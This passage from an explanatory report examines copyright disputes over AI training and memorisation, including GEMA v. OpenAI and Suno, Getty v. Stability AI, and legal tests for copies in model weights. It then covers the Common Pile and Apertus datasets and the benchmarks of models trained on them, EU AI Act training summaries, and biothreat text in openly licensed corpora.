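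This reasoning resembles the extraction tests on books, but the evidence was rougher. Because ChatGPT altered the lyrics, its answers don't show how much of each song the weights contained. GEMA attributed the alterations to the random choice of words when the model generates text, and said that the model contained the complete lyrics. Computing the probability that the model assigned to the original lyrics would have tested that claim more directly, and OpenAI was in the best position to do it.

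OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. The exception lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and correlations, unless the owner opts out. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but did not extend it to lyrics memorised during training, because those copies do more than prepare for an analysis. GEMA had opted out, but on this reasoning an owner could object to a memorised copy without doing so.

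*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, criticises the court for treating statistical traces as fixed copies and so undermining the exception. Under the ruling, a company can assemble its corpus lawfully and find out only after an expensive training run that the resulting model infringes.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run the service. Users can become responsible if they provoke a copy, but the court did not think asking for a song's lyrics was enough.

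The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages. The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment isn't final. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed an appeal at Munich's Higher Regional Court as pending in September 2026.

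### From lyrics to melodies

On July 31, 2026, the same Munich chamber ruled mostly for GEMA in its case against Suno, an American company whose program generates music. Conventus Law reports that GEMA gave the program only lyrics, a title and a style for each of six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Rasputin". The program returned recognisable melodies, though GEMA had repeated some requests up to 176 times.

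Suno argued that its parameters couldn't hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed storage of only six works, and that models memorise best what appears most often in the corpus. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards detail and keeps what people can hear. It accepted one matching output per work as sufficient evidence, because repeating the same request changes neither the model nor its probabilities.

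The court also said that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. This is much harsher than the result in the OpenAI case. OpenAI had told the court that it couldn't completely prevent its models from reproducing training data, so the Suno reasoning could count against it too. Suno can appeal the ruling.

### An image model in London

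Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator reportedly trained on more than 12 million of Getty's pictures (Mondaq). During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs.

That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns importing or distributing an "article" while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the model in the United Kingdom would have infringed Getty's copyright. Burges Salmon notes that Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs.

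Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on November 4, 2025. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works.

| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Where the disputed acts took place | Models on servers in Europe, including Germany | Training abroad, distribution in the UK |
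| Evidence from outputs | Recognisable lyrics in answer to simple questions | Claim about outputs dropped |
| Did the claimant say the model stored the works? | Yes | No |
| Was the model an infringing copy? | Yes | No |

Much of the difference between the results comes from the facts. An English court could find that a language model stores a novel it recites, and this wouldn't contradict Smith, because nobody in her case said the model contained copies. Her finding doesn't apply to image models in general either. Lemley and Cooper cite research in which computer scientists extracted training images from Stable Diffusion.

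Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. The main question is whether an "infringing copy" has to contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it, even if it had memorised nothing. This would be broader than the Munich rule, under which GEMA had to show that the lyrics were in the model. Developers would also find it harder to avoid English copyright law by training abroad.

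### Old definitions and a probabilistic store

American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, meaning that the work is stable enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a brief time. The stored form doesn't have to resemble the work, so a compressed music file is a copy of the song. Congress wrote this definition in 1976 with computers in mind, but it assumed they would give the same result every time. A music file plays the same song each time, whereas a model may produce a memorised passage on one try and different text on the next.

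Lemley and Cooper compare models to older technologies. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates planets as players reach them, and they expect a court would not consider the planets to be stored in the game beforehand. Microsoft Word has every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but it doesn't contain the play, because users would have to type it themselves.

The important difference in these comparisons is how much the user has to supply. A file name is enough to retrieve a stored book. Llama 3.1 70B can write out the first Harry Potter novel from a prompt of only a few words, so Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model. The same procedure recovers nothing close to the text of *Sandman Slim*, so they think the model contains no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

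The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose a model produces a memorised passage once in 1,000 tries. The other 999 answers weren't stored in the model, so it seems odd to say that the infringing one was. But each of those other answers might have had only a one in 100 million chance of appearing, which makes the memorised passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. Lemley and Cooper present both arguments and tentatively conclude that if extraction takes thousands of attempts, the model probably doesn't contain a copy in the legal sense.

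However, the number of attempts can be misleading. A passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may still be the most likely continuation, in which case software that searches for the most likely continuation can return it every time.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only when someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The melody in the Suno case, which appeared once in 176 tries, would be borderline under their test, but the Munich court treated it as a copy.

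This test would also be difficult for developers to apply. The result depends on the model and the work, and it could change after release if researchers find better ways to extract text. Testing about 0.1% of the books in Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of graphics processor time. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take about a thousand processor-years. Books3 is only a small part of Llama's training data.

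Even if a court found that a model contains a copy, the developer might not be liable. American courts could treat a copy that users can't reach as trivial, or find that keeping it in the model is fair use. An effective output filter would support the argument that the copy is trivial. It would help less under the Munich rule, because filtering the output doesn't remove the copy from the weights.

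### The case for a broader rule

A broader rule would treat everything a model has memorised as a copy, however hard it is to extract. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann point out that memorisation is a property of the model. Adjusting how randomly the model picks words changes how much memorised text it outputs, but not how much its weights contain. On this view, extraction only reveals a copy that training has already made, and an author's rights shouldn't depend on how skilled people are at extracting it. The US Copyright Office also considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy.

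Such a rule needs a minimum probability, because counting every text with a probability above zero, an option Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss, would include books that nobody has written yet. A more workable minimum is a probability too high to be coincidence. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains most of *The Da Vinci Code*, although much of that text would be impractical to extract.

### The case for counting only outputs

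Under the narrowest rule, a model would infringe only when it produces infringing text. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting a text doesn't necessarily show that the model contains a copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, it makes a comparison with brain scans, which software can use to reconstruct a picture that a person has seen. They reply that a separate program builds the picture from the scan, while a language model produces the text itself. Their reply is convincing for a model that recites a whole novel from its first few words.

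The policy argument for this rule is better. A copy that nobody can read doesn't replace a sale, and authors could still sue when a model outputs their work. Lemley and Cooper would prefer such a rule themselves, but they think it would require new legislation or a new reading of the existing law. American courts have generally refused to require that a copy communicate anything to anyone. (Besides Meta and Anthropic, Lemley has represented Stability AI in the past.)

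Open-weight models are the main difficulty for a rule that counts only outputs as copies, because other people can run them without a filter. If the weights don't count as a copy, an author may have to pursue each person who uses the model to generate their book, while the developer who distributed the model faces no claim for copying it.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice could settle part of this for Germany and the other member states in its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian press publisher, Like Company, sued Google over the use of its articles in answers by the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both those answers and the training of the model. The Court of Justice had not ruled by November 23, 2026, when *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) discussed the opinion of the Court's adviser.

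*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3, is advice to the judges in this case and does not bind them. Szpunar urges them not to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discusses training anyway and considers that it involves acts of reproduction. He also addresses the status of the trained model, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

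His main advice concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web when it answers a question. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could infringe press rights by giving an answer that lets readers skip the article or by getting past a paywall to collect the text, while facts remain free to use. If the judges follow this advice and leave training aside, the Munich appeal court will have to decide without their guidance whether GPT-4 contained the lyrics, unless it sends them its own questions.

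## The Common Pile: training on openly licensed text

A developer can avoid much of the dispute over copying by training only on text that anyone may copy. Because it chooses its sources by their licences, it needs no later filter for copyrighted works. The largest trial of this approach is the Common Pile, a corpus that EleutherAI and partners at universities and companies released in June 2025. EleutherAI's earlier corpus, the Pile, included Books3, which was taken down because of copyright complaints.

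### What the corpus holds

*The Common Pile v0.1* includes only public domain and openly licensed text. Public domain works have no copyright, either because it has expired, as with American books published before 1929, or because it never applied, as with text by US federal employees. Openly licensed works have an owner who lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, usually on condition that they credit the author. The dataset excludes works whose licences forbid commercial use or changes.

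The corpus draws on 30 sources and takes up 7.6 terabytes. The table shows some of the sources and their shares of the first model's training data.

| Source | Collected | After cleaning | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 4,775 GB | 260 GB | 13.0% |
| US patents | 1,003 GB | 661 GB | 4.1% |
| Research papers, all fields | 188 GB | 183 GB | 27.4% |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed Central | 159 GB | 147 GB | 3.7% |
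| Old books from three library collections | 148 GB | 102 GB | 1.9% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 104 GB | 90 GB | 13.5% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 260 GB | 58 GB | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 91 GB | 57 GB | 8.6% |
| News | 0.4 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.04% |
| All 30 sources | 7,558 GB | 1,838 GB | 100% |

Cleaning removed three quarters of the text, mostly code. Patents made up more than a third of the rest, but their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary prose. To decide how much of each source to use, the team trained a small model on each of the larger sources and compared the results. They then used only a quarter of the patents, but used the research papers, web pages and encyclopaedia articles six times each.

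### Licences that posters had no right to give

People often repost a song or a book under an open licence that only the copyright holder could grant. The Common Pile calls this licence laundering. A program that reads the licence on the page can't detect it, so the team accepted only sources where they were confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. They rejected several large collections for this reason, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers.

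The Common Pile team picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over a million videos. They also dropped wikis that consisted largely of song lyrics or transcripts. To find openly licensed web pages, they used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for a Creative Commons notice, the most common kind of open licence. Such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 sites with the most text that the software had found, and kept 537.

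A licence on a whole dataset can mislead developers too. FineWeb's open licence covers only the compilation, and the people who wrote the individual pages keep their rights. The Common Pile also leaves out text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

Some licensing mistakes probably remain. A government report in the public domain may quote a modern book, and owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024. Many authors also chose an open licence before they had any reason to think about AI training, so some might not have agreed to this use even though the law permits it.

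Crediting authors is also difficult. Anyone who republishes the corpus can list its authors, but researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's answer to the documents behind it. An answer that reproduces a passage verbatim without crediting its author could break the licence. Training repeatedly on the best sources makes verbatim reproduction more likely.

### The Comma models

To test the corpus, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The team compared each with models of about the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, and a model passes an exercise if any of its ten attempts works.

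| Model and training tokens | HellaSwag, everyday situations | PIQA, physical common sense | MMLU | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, 1 trillion | 62.6% | 70.8% | 42.4% | 36.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 1, 1 trillion | 76.2% | 77.2% | 34.8% | 19.9% | 53.4% |
| OpenLLaMA, 1 trillion | 72.6% | 78.0% | 40.3% | 27.6% | 54.5% |
| Comma, 2 trillion | 64.4% | 72.5% | 49.8% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
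| Llama 2, 2 trillion | 76.2% | 76.7% | 45.8% | 26.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek LLM, 2 trillion | 74.1% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 43.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion | 77.0% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 94.5% | 71.3% |

Comma did well on code and school subjects but poorly on questions about everyday situations. The team cites research showing that scores on HellaSwag, which tests this, depend heavily on training data such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which is rare in openly licensed text.

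The team writes that the first Comma model beat its rivals on more than half of the tests, but that count leaves out two of the five rivals. Against all five, Comma led on five of the 11 tests. The rivals also date from 2023 and early 2024, so their developers used older methods of selecting web text.

A smaller experiment compared the corpora more fairly by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7% over seven tests, and the one trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8%. Most of the gap came from HellaSwag and PIQA, while the two models scored about the same on science and school subjects. The model trained on the best of three earlier openly licensed corpora averaged 37.6%. Careful selection therefore helped a lot, but a good unlicensed corpus still produced a better model with the same amount of computing.

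### How much of the gap is computing

Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model from April 2025, scored 14 points higher on average than the better Comma model. Its training used about 20 times as much computing as Comma's did, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Doubling Comma's training from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens raised its average score by 2.7 points. If each further doubling added as much, matching Qwen3's computing would add about 12 points and close most of the gap.

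This extrapolation is generous because scores rarely rise so steadily and the training text would run out. The cleaned corpus holds roughly 460 billion tokens. Training Comma on 2 trillion tokens already meant repeating some sources up to 16 times, and the team thinks this much repetition limited the model's performance. Reaching 36 trillion tokens would take nearly 80 passes over the whole corpus.

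The best models of late 2026 are much further ahead, but these tests can't measure by how much. Comma fails more than half of HumanEval's short exercises, while GPT-6 Astra finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in web browsers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1,200 times as much computing as the larger Comma run. Nobody appears to have trained a model at that scale on only licensed text, so it's unknown how much of this larger gap comes from the data.

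### Apertus and withdrawn consent

The Swiss model family Apertus, which two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, relies on a weaker form of permission. Its developers used ordinary web text unless the site's owner had objected. Owners can object in their site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages they may collect. Many sites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, but by then Common Crawl had been storing their pages for years.

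Developers who respect robots.txt usually check it only when they collect a page. *Apertus* reports that its team also applied later objections to older copies. They took the million English and million non-English sites that had contributed the most text to FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They then downloaded each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If it blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the matching pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

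The method has gaps. The team kept text from sites that were offline or had no such file, and didn't check smaller sites. An owner who objected after January 2025 was too late for this model. The website's owner also controls the file, so a songwriter can't use it to withdraw lyrics that a fan has posted on someone else's site.

Honouring these objections seems to have hurt performance only slightly. Apertus 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, and each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Apertus scored 59.8% on HellaSwag against Llama's 60.0%, and 61.6% on MMLU against 63.4%. It shows no sign of Comma's weakness in everyday situations, presumably because most blogs and hobby sites had not opted out. The 70-billion-parameter version fell further behind, scoring 65.2% on MMLU against 75.9% for the Llama model of that size. The team suspects that it adjusted the weights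 too slowly during training. The missing pages are unlikely to be the cause, since the smaller version nearly matched Llama without them.

The Apertus team planted passages from old books in the training corpus to test whether the model would memorise them. Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in training, prevented nearly all memorisation of these passages, but the model still reproduced 22 of 10,672 largely intact. All 22 were from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems.

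These works appear on the web in many layouts. A moved line break is enough to make Goldfish loss skip different tokens in two copies, which lets the model learn the whole passage. Popular modern novels also circulate in many versions, so the method may be weakest for the books whose owners are most likely to sue, though the team didn't test any of these novels.

### What European law asks of developers

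The Apertus team designed its data rules with European law in mind. Under the EU's exception for text and data mining, copyright owners who opt out should do so in machine-readable form if their text is on the web. The AI Act also requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including those that give their models away, to publish a summary of its training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy has to cover how the developer recognises opt-outs.

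Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Its copyright chapter commits them to obey robots.txt, not bypass paywalls, and avoid sites that authorities have found to persistently infringe copyright. They also promise to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to accept complaints from copyright owners. A company that kept these promises wouldn't have downloaded the pirate libraries behind the Bartz settlement.

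It is less clear which opt-outs count. Robots.txt is the best known, but owners also state their wishes in terms of service and file metadata, and these can contradict each other. Biga (2026) supports the opt-out system in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, but wants standard formats and clear rules on when an objection is valid. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a project of a technology lobby group, Wham (2026) fears that the European Commission will require formats that don't work and prefers international standards. Both speak for the companies that would have to comply, but owners also need a standard because a crawler will ignore an objection it can't read.

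Biga also argues that it may be better to protect authors at the output stage than during training. Output protections would help less with open-weight models, because users can run them without output filters. Under the Munich ruling against OpenAI, a developer that respected every opt-out could still infringe copyright if its model memorised lyrics.

### The public summaries and their enforcement

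The summary follows a six-page form that the European Commission published in July 2025. The form covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, users' data, text generated by other models, and how the developer handled opt-outs and illegal content. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders, among others, exercise their rights. However, the law requires a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, so even a complete one may not show a novelist whether a particular book was in the corpus.

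Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content, a duty that has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026 and found five, none from a major developer. Some large companies have published since then, including OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra and Google for Gemma 4. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, including the commercial models that reproduced parts of Harry Potter.

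The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can examine models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese news article, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), adds that anyone can now report a suspected breach. Companies that build products on a model can use a separate channel to complain about its developer's copyright policy.

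On August 24 the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected them to have their documents ready by then, and either to have signed the Code or to meet its terms in another way. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

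### Is licensed text enough?

The Common Pile paper concludes that good performance needn't come at the expense of creators' rights. Its results support this for small models that answer science questions or write simple code. For larger models, the main obstacle is the amount of text. The cleaned corpus has 460 billion tokens, about a thirteenth of Olmo 3's training mix and a thirtieth of what Apertus was trained on. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, with about half of the text in the Common Pile dating from 2020 or later, but developers' needs have grown faster.

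The corpus also has gaps in the kinds of writing it covers. Its news comes from 20 outlets that publish under open licenses. They include Global Voices and Tasnim, an agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but no major Western newspaper. This selection reflects which outlets want to spread their work for free, and it could affect both which current events a model can describe and how it describes them. The novels are nearly all a century old, and more recent books are mostly textbooks and academic works, so the corpus contains little modern fiction or everyday dialogue.

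A developer could fill some of these gaps without going back to unlicensed web text. It could pay newspapers and publishers for licences, or let the model look up recent news with a search tool. In the United States, it could also buy and scan books, as Anthropic did, if it did not share the corpus.

### Open licences and harmful text

A licence covers permission to copy a text, so selecting text by licence doesn't exclude information that someone could misuse. Research funders often require scientists to publish under open licences, so the Common Pile is unusually rich in scientific text. Its main collection of papers includes about 1.5 million on biology and 2.4 million on medicine, with some counted under both. PubMed Central adds 3.8 million biomedical articles. The team ran toxicity classifiers on many of its sources but not on these papers, and such classifiers wouldn't have flagged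 a virology article that contained no offensive language.

Security text can be included just as easily. The corpus has 23 million discussion threads from GitHub, where programmers report and fix errors. These threads carry the licence of the software they concern, so a detailed report of a flaw in an open-source program is free to use. A government warning about the same flaw would be too, because text by federal employees is in the public domain.

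A developer who wanted a model without biothreat knowledge would still have to filter this corpus. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 8% of web documents, and it would probably flag a much larger share here because many of the listed terms are common in biology. Papers provide almost a third of Comma's training tokens and may explain its good scores in science, so a broad filter would remove some of the text that matters most to the model's performance.
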